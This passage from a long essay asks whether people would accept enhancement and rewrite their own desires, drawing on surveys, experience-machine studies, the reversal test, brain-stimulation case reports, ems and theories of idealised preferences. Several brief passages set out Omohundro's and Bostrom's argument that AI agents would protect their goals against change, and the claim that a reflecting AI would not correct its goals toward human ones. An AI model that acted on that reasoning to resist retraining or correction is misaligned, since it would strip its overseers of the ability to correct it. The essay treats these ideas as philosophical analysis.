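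Companies now sell what these surveys described. In 2025 the American firms Nucleus Genomics and Herasight offered embryo tests that included predictions of intelligence, at prices from about $6,000 to $50,000. Some parents want this enough to pay, but we can't infer from their choices what most parents would do, because under 3% of American babies are conceived by IVF, and few of those parents could spend $50,000 on a test.

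Brain implants are further from ordinary experience, and people like them less. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 American adults, 78% said they would not want a computer chip in their brain that let them process information much faster and more accurately, though 77% favoured implants that would help paralysed people to move. In a 2016 Pew survey with somewhat different wording, 66% had said they would not want an implant to improve their thinking. Implants received a great deal of publicity between the two surveys, so if familiarity reduces resistance, hearing about a technology doesn't seem to be enough.

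### A machine for pleasant experiences

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a much larger change in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A machine could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing it was all happening. Nozick expected people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. He thought they also want to do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with reality.

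Felipe De Brigard suspected that people might refuse to enter such a machine only because they don't want to leave the life they know. In a study published in 2010, he reversed the choice by asking participants to imagine a stranger coming to the door and explaining that they had been in a machine all along, by mistake. They could stay and forget the conversation, or return to their real life. One group was told nothing about that life, another that they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

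Only half of the students told they would be millionaires in real life chose to leave, fewer than we would expect if people strongly preferred reality for its own sake. But each group had only about two dozen students, and leaving meant losing everyone they loved, whether or not those people were real. In Nozick's version, choosing reality doesn't involve that loss. Someone could care a great deal about reality and still be unable to leave her children on a stranger's word.

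Dan Weijers (2014) tried to keep familiarity from favoring either option. He asked people to advise a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half far more. Neither option alone was the stranger's normal life, and the adviser had no friends to lose. Weijers also gave people Nozick's original choice and asked for their reasons. Some worried that the machine might break down, which the story rules out, so they were not answering the question Nozick had asked.

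Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the machine with less alarming ways to get the same kind of benefit. They offered some people a pill that produces pleasant experiences, and others a pill that helps a person function better.

| Study | Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter Nozick's machine | 29% |
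| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill for pleasant experiences | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill for better functioning | 89% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, real life as a millionaire artist | 50% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, real life in prison | 87% |
| Weijers | Advise a stranger to choose the machine | 55% |

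The starting point clearly matters, since far more people would stay in the machine than enter it. But contact with reality seems to matter too. If only pleasure counted, nearly everyone should have advised the stranger to choose the machine, and 45% didn't. The popularity of the functioning pill also suggests this, because the pill helps people do things in the world they already live in. The pleasure pill's greater popularity fits both explanations, since a pill is more familiar than a tank and also leaves a person among her friends.

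### The reversal test

A few years before De Brigard's experiment, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had turned the same suspicion into a general method. Their 2006 article *The Reversal Test* is about *status quo bias*, an unjustified preference for how things happen to be. The economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap one for the other. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had. Other students, who could choose either item from the start, split almost evenly.

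Bostrom and Ord apply their test to someone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence:

1. Ask whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead. Almost everyone says no.
2. If both a rise and a fall would be bad, the present level must be at least a local peak, better than anything a little above or below it.
3. Intelligence could have had many other average levels, so it would be surprising if the present one happened to be best.
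4. The objector should therefore explain why it is best. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Sometimes the explanation is easy. Raising or lowering body temperature by five degrees would kill people, because the body's chemistry works within a narrow range. Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution may have produced a good level of some traits, and that changing a trait can bring risks and burdens even if the new level would be better.

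To deal with those risks and drawbacks, they add a *double reversal test*. Imagine that a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists can't remove it, but they have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Most people would take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than people are today. Anyone who would refuse to damage our brains to prevent this seems to accept that higher intelligence would be an improvement, and it is hard to see why the same therapy would be wrong without the poison.

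This is a strong argument against people who think more intelligence would be harmful in itself, but a weaker one against those who object to the means. They can refuse to deliberately damage people's brains because they think doing harm is worse than passing up a benefit, and still see no pressing reason to alter healthy people.

### Attachment to a human life

The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects to a different part of the argument. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he accepts moderate enhancement but opposes what he calls radical enhancement, which would take people's abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He thinks some experiences and ways of living are valuable for humans but may have no value for other kinds of beings. A radically enhanced person might find our friendships, sports and novels as dull as we find a toddler's games. Neither her boredom with them nor our wish to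 keep them would be a mistake.

On this view, large changes in intelligence look bad in both directions because a large fall would take people away from what they care about, and a large rise might too. The present level doesn't have to be best from a neutral standpoint, because people don't choose from one.

Others defend a similar attachment without relying on species. G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Few parents would exchange their child for a more talented one, and we don't call them biased for that. Jacob Nebel (2015) applied this idea to Bostrom and Ord's argument, concluding that a preference for the status quo can be rational if the status quo contains things worth keeping.

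These replies work better for large changes than for small ones. Remembering names more easily wouldn't cost anyone their friendships, and Agar doesn't claim that it would. The replies are also a problem for anyone who hopes that attachment will preserve human life as it is. If people rightly value the life they have, then people born into an enhanced life could value theirs in the same way and refuse to go back.

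When people refuse radical enhancement in a survey, it is very hard to tell whether they are attached to human life or put off by something unfamiliar. Every respondent has lived a human life and none has lived a radically enhanced one, so the two possible causes always occur together, as sweetness and calories did in the honey and the roots. Waiting to see whether resistance fades wouldn't fully settle the question. If people came to accept implants after living alongside those who had them, they might have lost a groundless fear, or the experience might have changed what they value.

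The difference matters for forecasts because the two explanations can agree about the next step and disagree about where the steps lead. Suppose, as an invented example, that people will accept a 5% improvement in memory and refuse a 50% one. If they dislike only large departures from whatever they are used to, they will accept another 5% once the first has become normal, and after nine rounds they will have passed the 50% they refused, since

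$$1.05^9 \approx 1.55.$$

If people are attached to having a recognisably human memory, they will stop changing it at some point, though they may not know where until they get there. Recent behaviour suggests that people will change in small steps whether or not they have this attachment. Many people who wouldn't accept a chip in their brain have taken GLP-1 drugs, which they could stop after a week.

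## Would people who could rewrite their own desires keep them?

An appetite drug weakens a few desires for as long as someone takes it. If people could permanently rewrite any desire, a forecaster would have to predict which ones they would keep, and people would choose using the desires they already had. Some AI researchers argue that anyone in this position would protect her goals, since replacing a goal is usually a bad way to achieve it. But a series of small changes could leave her with desires she would have refused to adopt all at once.

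### Why Gandhi refuses the pill

To illustrate the argument that people would keep their desires, Yudkowsky imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be killed. He knows that he would commit murder if he took the pill, and he judges that outcome by what he wants now, so he refuses.

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes a general argument of this kind about advanced AI systems. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it had cared about.

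Suppose that someone scores every outcome with a function $U$. With her present goals she will do $a$, the best thing available by that score, and with new goals she would do $a'$. Somebody may also offer her a reward for changing, worth $b$ to her now. She should accept only if

$$U(a') + b > U(a).$$

Since $a$ is already the best option by her present score, $U(a')$ can't be higher than $U(a)$. So unless she is rewarded for the change, she has nothing to gain from it and usually something to lose. The same is true of goals that aren't admirable, so a man who lived to collect stamps would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to them.

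An agent can sometimes benefit from changing its own desires. Omohundro mentions that an agent in a conflict might gain from acquiring a real desire for revenge and letting its opponent see it, because its threats would become believable. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds that an agent might make keeping its promises a goal in itself so that others would trust it. It might also change its goals because it has a goal about them, such as wanting to be motivated by compassion.

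Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Any sensible agent changes its other goals as it learns. He also notes that people often seem happy to let their final values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are.

Armstrong predicted that people who could modify themselves freely would probably keep little of what they now value. Turner argued for stability by imagining that he had pills that could change his values to anything, and that he understood what each would do. He asked whether Armstrong really expected him to pick one that left his new values almost completely unrelated to his old ones. Armstrong replied that this was the wrong angle, though he had introduced it himself, and turned to contraception, which they went on to disagree about.

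Most people would probably refuse such a pill for the same reason Gandhi would. But Turner's question is about a single choice that the chooser fully understands, and Armstrong's prediction could come true without anyone making that choice.

### One small change after another

Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* describes how people could gradually come to accept changes to their desires that they would reject today. Few people today like the idea of editing their brains to be perfectly satisfied forever. But someone having a bad day might edit hers to feel just a little better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less unappealing, so she makes another small adjustment. She can always make more, and she can see other people who are never unhappy.

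In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, changes the offer to Gandhi in a similar way. Gandhi would refuse to become a murderer even for a million dollars, but suppose the pill reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He would still be extremely peaceful, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives. In the formula above, $b$ is now large and the loss from changing is tiny, so he accepts.

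Gandhi might decide to take five pills and stop at 95% of his original pacifism. But by the time he decides about a sixth, he cares slightly less about pacifism, and 90% seems fine to him. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable becoming 5% more murderous, he will end up killing people, although no version of him ever agreed to a large change.

A Gandhi who foresaw all this would refuse the first pill unless he had some way to stop. So the drift depends on people looking only a step or two ahead or misjudging what their later selves will do. Both are plausible. Alexander compares the case to playing a computer game at midnight and deciding, every ten minutes until sunrise, to play for just ten minutes more.

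### How much would be left?

Alexander's Gandhi loses five percentage points of his original pacifism at each stage, so he has none left after twenty. A gentler version takes 5% of whatever remains. Suppose, as an invented example, that a woman has 100 values and that each change to her mind preserves 95% of those she still has. After 20 changes and after 50, the share of her original values that she keeps is

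$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.95^{50} \approx 0.08.$$

She never gives up more than a twentieth of her values at once, and she ends up with almost none of them. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions, however:

| Assumption | Kept after 20 changes | Kept after 50 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Every change costs 5% of the original values that remain | 36% | 8% |
| The first change costs 5%, and each later one half as much as the one before | 90% | 90% |
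| She never touches 60 of her 100 values, and the other 40 shrink by 5% each time | 74% | 63% |
| She refuses any change that would leave her with less than 90% of her original values | 90% | 90% |

In the second row, she runs out of things she wants to change, as someone might after getting rid of a phobia and a bad temper. The third row could describe a parent who would change her taste in food but never her love for her children. The calculation also assumes that a lost value never returns and that values can be counted. Nobody has measured any of these quantities in people, so the calculation shows only that a series of acceptable changes can leave someone with very different values from the ones she started with.

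The last row of the table shows that a commitment to the starting point blocks the drift. Two changes leave the woman with 90.25% of her original values. A third would leave about 86%, so she refuses it, even though it is no bigger than the first two. Without the commitment, she would have compared the result of the third change only with the values she held after the second.

The commitment also has to survive the changes. If she comes to care less about her original values, she may also care less about a promise to protect them. Alexander's Gandhi therefore gives his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. Alexander also suggests choosing a limit that stands out, such as midnight for someone who needs to stop playing a game. By that reasoning, "I will never change how I feel about my children" would be easier to keep than "I will stop at 90%".

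Some people might not want to stop rewriting their desires. One reader of Sotala's essay asked why anyone should favor the present, since the people we become might prefer being who they are. Another claimed to hate human nature and welcomed a replacement.

### Desires that disagree with each other

The formula for Gandhi's choice assumes that he has a single consistent set of goals. Most people don't, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt illustrated in 1971 with two drug addicts. Each wants to take the drug and also wants not to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on her desire to abstain, while the wanton addict doesn't care which desire she acts on, according to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare. The unwilling addict has a meta-preference against her craving. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt thinks she lacks free will because the desire she acts on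 isn't the one she wants to act on.

Suppose someone offers the unwilling addict a pill that permanently removes the craving. The stability argument implies that she will refuse, as Gandhi did, if her goal is to get the drug, and that she will accept if her goal is to be free of the craving. So the argument doesn't predict her choice until someone decides which of her desires counts as her goal, and her past behaviour can't settle that. The wanton addict's answer might depend on which desire was stronger when she heard the offer.

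Many people condemn some of their own desires without being addicted to anything. A reader commenting on *What is human morals and metamorals?* pointed out that we favor some of the values evolution gave us at the expense of others. The reader thought most people in that discussion would gladly give up, for example, being most motivated when there is someone to fear and hate.

The essay *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* discusses a milder case. People with pollen allergies have to care about pollen because it makes them sneeze and interrupts their thinking, and they happily take a drug that lets them stop caring. The essay asks whether people's willingness to change a concern shows that it is morally insignificant. Willingness seems an unreliable sign, since a salesman might be just as happy to lose his guilt about lying. Taking the allergy drug is also consistent with Bostrom's version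 of the stability argument, because few people care about pollen for its own sake.

A forecaster should therefore expect people to keep the desires they would defend and remove many of those they wouldn't. This prediction is more useful than predicting that they will keep everything, but it requires knowing what people would defend. Two people with the same temper could make opposite choices about it if one is ashamed of it and the other thinks it stops people from taking advantage of him.

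### Reflection has to start somewhere

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people who thought carefully about their desires would all decide to keep the same ones. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that people can judge whether they have the right values only by the values they already have. Evolution didn't even make people wish they wanted to spread their genes, so those who learn what natural selection favoured don't decide to spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics.

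Yudkowsky and Soares also think the result depends on the path a person happens to take. They know several people who trace their philosophy of life to a thought they had one day when they were about six. These people don't think the thought was inevitable. If something had prevented it that day, it might not have come to them two days later, or might not have had the same effect.

This is weak evidence by itself, because people are bad at judging what shaped their character and like a good story about it. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of values changing in adults are more convincing. Someone drives to the supermarket only because she needs groceries, but after a hundred trips she has grown fond of the route and would miss it if she moved away. She now values the drive for its own sake as well as for the groceries, a change that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't allow for.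 People have also gone from not caring about slavery, because the slaves were strangers, to thinking that it mattered.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it is easy to add meta-preferences to the theory, but they think what happens in people is notably messier. A forecaster would have to know what people want now and predict which moral arguments they will invent and which of those will persuade them.

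The abolition of slavery also suggests that reflection is less haphazard than the childhood stories imply, because country after country reached the same conclusion during the nineteenth century. But they didn't reach it independently. Campaigners read each other's pamphlets, the British navy seized slave ships, and the United States fought a civil war, so the agreement may owe as much to influence and force as to reflection.

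Their main concern is AI, and they use the human case to argue that an AI reflecting on its goals wouldn't correct them to match ours. The same reasoning applies to people who rewrite themselves. Someone who is fond of her curiosity will keep it, while someone who values it only for finding things out may replace it with something more efficient.

### What people already want to change about themselves

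Nobody can yet rewrite their desires at will, but psychologists have asked people which parts of their personality they would like to change. In 2014 Nathan Hudson and Brent Roberts reported that large majorities wanted to become more outgoing, more conscientious and more emotionally stable. People who had less of a trait tended to want more of it. Gwendolyn Gardiner, Erica Baranski and colleagues later surveyed about 13,000 students in more than 50 countries and found that 60% were trying to change their personality. The share ranged from 21% in Kenya to 82% in Thailand.

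Most of these wishes don't conflict with the stability argument. A student who wants to be more conscientious usually sees it as a way to get better grades or panic less before exams, which are goals she already has.

Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked in 2020 whether people also want to be more moral. People were generally less interested in changing traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in changing traits such as anxiety. This fits Goodwin's earlier research with Riis and Simmons, in which few people wanted a pill to make them kinder. People may be protecting their moral values, as Gandhi did, or they may be complacent, since most think they are already honest enough. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking about changes in both directions. Someone protecting her honesty should object strongly to a pill that reduces it, while someone who is merely complacent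 might take one in return for a modest payment.

Saying that you want to change also takes little effort. In a 2019 study by Hudson and colleagues, students chose weekly challenges meant to change their personality, such as talking to a stranger. Those who completed more of the challenges changed more in the direction they wanted, but accepting a challenge without completing it didn't help. A pill would remove the effort, so more people might go through with the change, but they would also lose the weeks in which they could have reconsidered.

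### Patients who could turn up the current

Surgeons have implanted electrodes in the brains of well over 100,000 people, mainly to treat Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. Doctors normally limit how far patients can adjust the current. In a few published cases, patients had more control or asked for more stimulation than they needed.

Charles Moan and Robert Heath reported in 1972 on a young man who could stimulate his own brain by pressing a button. He pressed it as many as 1,500 times in a session and protested vigorously when the researchers disconnected him. The button had brought him closer than most people to the bliss of Nozick's experience machine, and he wanted to keep using it. The experiment is now notorious, partly because Heath was trying to change the man's sexual orientation.

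In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode meant to relieve her chronic pain, which also gave her erotic sensations. At worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged other people to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back. She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and her attempts to limit her own use failed because the people guarding the device gave in.

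In 2012 Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described a German case with a calmer outcome. The patient had electrodes for obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, and his doctors tried several voltages. At four volts he felt extremely happy, but at five the happiness was too much for him and his anxiety rose, so they settled on three. The next day he asked them to turn it up a little because he wanted to feel a bit happier for the next few weeks, but the neurologist refused.

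His request is much like the first step in Sotala's story. But unlike Sotala's character, he had already felt what lay further up the scale, and he hadn't liked all of it. We don't know whether he would have asked for another small increase a month later.

Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported a harder choice in 2004. Stimulation allowed a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease to move, but his doctors could find no setting that did so without making him manic. They switched it off so that he could decide with a clear mind. He could stay off it and be bedridden in a nursing home, or go back on it and live in a psychiatric hospital. He chose the stimulation. Like people who accept a smaller appetite to lose weight, he agreed to a change in his mind to get something he already wanted, and he decided while that change was not influencing him.

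These patients were all ill, and doctors publish such cases because they are unusual, so the cases can't show how often healthy people would behave this way. But they show that someone with direct control over a strong pleasure may keep triggering it even while she wishes she wouldn't. Gandhi doesn't face this problem in the thought experiment, because he has never taken the pill and so can't be tempted by it.

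### Which copies would there be more of?

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) considers which people's desires would spread through economic competition, rather than which desires individuals would choose. Hanson imagines that engineers can scan a human brain and run it as software. This *em*, as he calls it, would remember being the original person and would want the same things. Companies could copy their best workers as often as they liked, and wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running the computers. Hanson concludes that most ems would be copies of perhaps fewer than a thousand people, chosen because their copies were the most productive for their cost. These people would be willing to work for most of their waking hours. Many would also accept being copied for a few hours to do one job, after which the copy would end.

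An invented example shows how little the typical person's wishes might matter. Engineers scan 1,000 people, and 999 of the resulting ems refuse to be copied. The other one agrees, and so do all her copies. If their number doubles every month, there are 1,024 of them after ten months, more than half of all ems. After twenty months there are over a million, or 99.9% of the population. A survey that correctly predicted the choices of almost all the original thousand would still have been wrong about nearly everyone alive two years later.

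Collins and Page's forecast about large families relies on the same kind of selection, but that selection takes generations. Selection through copying could take months, leaving much less time for people to change their minds or for governments to react.

Hanson expects ems to remain recognisably human, with friendships, rivalries and love affairs. Sotala fears that competition would remove much more of their humanity than Hanson expects. He describes an experiment from the 1960s in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's RNA, its genetic material, in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself. The strands that copied fastest took over each time he moved some of the RNA to a new dish. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to about 220, because it no longer needed the parts that had helped it survive outside the dish. Sotala also quotes Bostrom's worry that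 the most competitive minds might do nothing but dreary, repetitive work, with no place for art, play or friendship.

Hanson and Sotala differ mostly because Hanson assumes that engineers will be able to copy brains long before they understand them well enough to redesign them. Competition can then only select among kinds of people who already exist. This assumption makes his forecast much more definite, but it also excludes a world where people can freely rewrite their desires. If ems could edit themselves, a copy might not keep the wish to be copied. If employers did the editing, a forecaster would need to know what employers wanted and what the ems would put up with.

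Hanson also assumed that ems would arrive before other software could do most human jobs, which looks much less likely now than it did in 2016. If other software did those jobs, companies would have little reason to copy people.

People could also decide to limit the competition. Bostrom has suggested that a single worldwide authority might control this sort of evolution, though Sotala doubts this would work. Dozens of countries already ban human cloning, so governments are willing to forbid at least some kinds of copying. But a ban on ems would have to hold almost everywhere, because one permissive country could run millions of them and sell their work abroad.

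## Can reflection settle what we would want where our concepts fail?

People who can rewrite their desires need to know whether a change would be an improvement or a loss, and they can't learn this from their past behaviour. Many philosophers would turn to idealised preferences instead, because a person could have these even about situations she has never faced.

### An adviser who knows everything

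The philosopher Peter Railton worked out one version of this idea in 1986. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, character and circumstances, and who reasons without mistakes. This ideal adviser would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, so on Railton's account clear liquids are good for him.

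Railton asks what the adviser would want the real Lonnie to want, because the two have different needs. The adviser already knows everything, so he has no use for a medical book, but he might want Lonnie to read one.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea to all of humanity. He meant it as a goal for a superhuman AI, but he starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, when in fact it is in box B. There is a clear sense in which he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. To find people's volition in harder cases, he asks what they would want if they:

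- **knew more**, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes;
- **thought faster**, like someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find and prefer a simpler way after another week's thought;
- **were more the people they wished they were**;
- **had grown up farther together**, because people shape each other's values and nobody develops theirs in a padded cell.

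To explain the third condition, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others, when his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

Railton idealises a person's knowledge and reasoning. Yudkowsky also idealises her character and the society around her, and he wants an AI to act only where different people's idealised preferences agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that nearly everyone might agree on not being turned into paperclips, but not on the best pizza toppings.

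Yudkowsky expected some extrapolations to be unreliable. The result might be unpredictable, contradictory, or too far from a person's present views for her to understand. He thought such results should carry more weight as warnings than as instructions. For example, if there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp, we shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but we should probably stop anyone from destroying it all.

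### Comparing lives from the inside

An ideal adviser helping Marta decide whether to become a nun or a jazz singer would have to know what both lives would be like for her. David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the mid-1990s that no single mind could know this about all the lives open to a person.

A written description of a life isn't enough, for the reason Paul gave about vampires. Sobel therefore considers an adviser who lives each life in turn. But the order would matter, since someone who had spent forty years on stage would experience the convent differently from someone who went there first. Some lives also depend on not knowing the alternatives. Someone who remembers city life can't share the experience of a person who has known only an Amish community.

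One remedy is to erase the adviser's memory before each life and restore all the memories at the end. She would then suddenly remember thousands of lives, each with its own loves and standards, and Sobel doubts that she could judge them sensibly. She might also see the real Marta's limited life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that Marta would be better off dead.

Rosati objects that personality limits which lives a person can appreciate. If Marta is shy, she can't find out what singing to a crowd is like for someone who loves attention unless she stops being shy. A version of her flexible enough to appreciate every possible life would no longer have her character, and it isn't clear why Marta should care what such an adviser wants for her.

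Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson replied in 2013 by proposing a parliament of idealised Martas who have developed along different paths and who vote and bargain with each other. No single mind then has to take in every life, but somebody still has to choose who sits in the parliament and how it votes.

Sobel and Rosati's objections also matter less for small choices. Lonnie's adviser needs to know about milk and dehydration, not about every life Lonnie could lead. The objections are strongest for choices between very different lives, which are the choices people would face if they could redesign themselves.

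### Which procedure?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) raises a problem that would remain even if one mind could consider everything at once. He imagines a robot whose goal is written in a particular place in its program. Engineers could make the robot cleverer and then check that the goal had not changed. People have no such place in their minds, only a jumble of desires, habits and beliefs that idealisation is supposed to turn into a consistent set of values. There is nothing to check the result against, so nobody can tell whether the process has revealed a person's values or replaced them.

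Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Her ideal self should read the book if it offers a better view of life, but not if it is a kind of brainwashing. After reading it, she would think it had given her a better view of life, but that doesn't help her decide now.

The order in which she learns things may matter too. Suppose she thinks she should give half of an inheritance to strangers. The egoist's novel moves her halfway towards giving nothing, and an altruist's novel moves her halfway towards giving everything. If she reads the egoist first, her answer goes from 50% to 25% and then up to 62.5%, but if she reads the altruist first, it goes from 50% to 75% and then down to 37.5%. Rereading the two books in turn wouldn't settle her answer, because she would end up switching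 between giving a third and giving two thirds.

Giving people full information is one candidate for a procedure that is best for everyone, but Carlsmith points out that someone with full information would need a mind vastly larger than ours. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being can't explain why, except that it is a little like happiness, and insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or lost its way. Knowing all the facts also wouldn't tell someone how to settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake.

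Another option is to let each person's present views determine the procedure. But people have conflicting views of their own about how to reflect. This option also assumes that meta-preferences should overrule ordinary desires, and it leaves no room for someone to be wrong about how she ought to reflect. We can't correct her by asking which procedure her ideal self would choose, because we first need a procedure to find her ideal self. The fact that people approve of a procedure after going through it doesn't justify it either, since a person brainwashed into loving paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing.

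Carlsmith concludes that when someone decides which of her possible selves to trust, she partly creates her values. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants idealised preferences to be a fixed standard. It is also a problem for a forecaster, who would have to predict how people will reflect as well as what they will conclude.

### Seven steps to a world of rocks

In an essay called "Mahatma Armstrong", Armstrong describes how his own values might develop if each version of him could choose the values of the next:

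1. The real Armstrong wants to care more about other people.
2. His successor cares perfectly about all humans, and decides to care more about animals.
3. The next version sees no good reason to favour humans, and decides to care equally about all sentient creatures.
4. The next worries that nobody can define sentience clearly, so he extends his concern to all living things.
5. The boundary of life isn't clear either, because of viruses, so the next decides to value everything worthwhile, including art.
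6. The next finds beauty in everything, and makes himself value everything.
7. The last is distressed that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

In the story of Gandhi's pills, money tempts him to accept each small loss. In Armstrong's scenario, every version thinks he is becoming a better person. Armstrong claims only that his values could develop this way, not that they inevitably would. He accepts that we might trust how the people we want to be would act, but he doesn't trust them to choose well who to become next.

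Several readers replied that the steps contain mistakes that a cleverer Armstrong would notice. One pointed out that altruism means concern for the welfare of others, and that rocks have no welfare. On this reading, the later versions have only widened the class of "others" without asking why anyone belongs in it, which doesn't make them more altruistic. Another reader noted that deciding to value all worthwhile things is circular.

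These replies address this particular path, but not a better-argued one. Some readers therefore wanted every later version of Armstrong to need the first Armstrong's approval, which would have stopped him before the rocks. But one of them noted that a committed racist with the same veto would never accept a version of himself who had learned better. Another reader compared Armstrong to an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women.

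Another suggestion was to let the first and last versions of Armstrong argue and see whether the first is convinced. Someone would then have to decide what counts as fair persuasion, which is as hard here as in Armstrong's case of the ten-minute conversation. The last version might, for example, consider hypnosis an acceptable way to talk to less intelligent beings.

### When agreement is enough

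Defenders of idealisation don't need every procedure to give the same answer to every question. In the earlier example, the altruist who reads both books gives away at least a third of her inheritance, whichever book she reads first. She therefore knows that she shouldn't keep everything, even though she doesn't know exactly how much to give.

Carlsmith offers this reply himself. None of his remotely plausible ideal selves would want to spend everything on eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him. He might also reasonably prefer a world made by any of them to one he made now without further reflection. Vagueness about other cases needn't undermine these judgments, since some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald person may have.

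One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested moving in small steps. People could first correct the most obvious problems, such as having to decide during an emergency, and let the slightly better versions of themselves decide what to correct next. The reader thought this would help little after the first few steps, once only hard questions remained. The approach also relies on each version choosing the next one well, and Armstrong doubts that they would.

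Agreement is less reassuring if the procedure itself produces it. A reader of "Mahatma Armstrong" observed that if people with very different values all converge on a few outcomes, the process may have shaped the result more than their values did. If everyone who reads the egoist's novel becomes an egoist, their agreement doesn't show that they already wanted to be egoists. Agreement between very different procedures is better evidence, especially if those procedures also preserve some differences between people who began with different values.

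Defenders can therefore say a good deal about outcomes that nearly every way of reflecting would reject, but much less about whether to become a being whose pleasures nobody alive can understand.

### A race of willing slaves

The word "slave" normally implies service, coercion and misery. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong imagines a race that is born wanting to serve and enjoys it. Science fiction and fantasy contain several such races, and Douglas Adams invented an animal that wants to be eaten.

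This is another case of model splintering. People formed their preference against slavery in a world where slaves suffered and longed to be free. Someone who hates slavery because of the suffering has nothing to object to here, and someone who hates the coercion may not either. Yet most readers probably still feel something is wrong. Armstrong notes that some preferences still hold, since we would remain quite sure we didn't want to be slaves ourselves.

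Some decisions are also easy once such a race exists. Armstrong sees no point in freeing people who don't want freedom. It is harder to decide whether to change their desires so that they want it, and whether it would be better to do so gradually and indirectly than by force.

One of Armstrong's readers compared the race to a man whom a wizard has brainwashed into being a willing slave. Most people would want to restore his old desires, even against his present wishes. Armstrong answered that the man had preferences about his own future before the wizard changed him, while the new race had none. The reader replied that people also have preferences about their descendants and other beings, and asked why those should count for less.

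An ideal adviser might not solve the problem. She could know exactly how happy the servants were and how their makers had designed them, and still have to decide whether her objection to slavery covered them.

In 2011, Peter de Blanc studied a more mathematical version of this problem, in which an artificial agent has a goal defined by the states in its model of the world, then replaces that model with a better one. His method looks for the translation between the two models that best preserves how actions lead from one state to another. Each new state then gets its value from the old states it corresponds to. This gives sensible values when the new model describes the same rooms in more detail. But if the old model has one room where the new model has two, and actions affect both in the same way, the translation can't determine which one the agent should have wanted.

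Sometimes an old concept has only one reasonable successor. Armstrong told AXRP that this was roughly true of energy when relativity replaced Newton's physics. Temperature has at least two successors, the quantity physicists measure and the feeling of being hot or cold. "Slavery" seems more like temperature, because in the new case one person could keep the idea of suffering while someone else keeps the idea of a being that exists for another's use.

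### Extend the concept, decide afresh or stay away

People often deal with a new case by extending an old concept to it. Armstrong's favourite example is the American declaration that "all men are created equal". Its writers did not mean that women should vote, but he sees a fairly direct connection between their words and the campaign for women's suffrage. That connection is much easier to see afterwards, when we know which extension people accepted. People could forbid the race of servants by extending the idea that slavery is wrong, or allow it by extending respect for what others want, and either extension would preserve something they care about.

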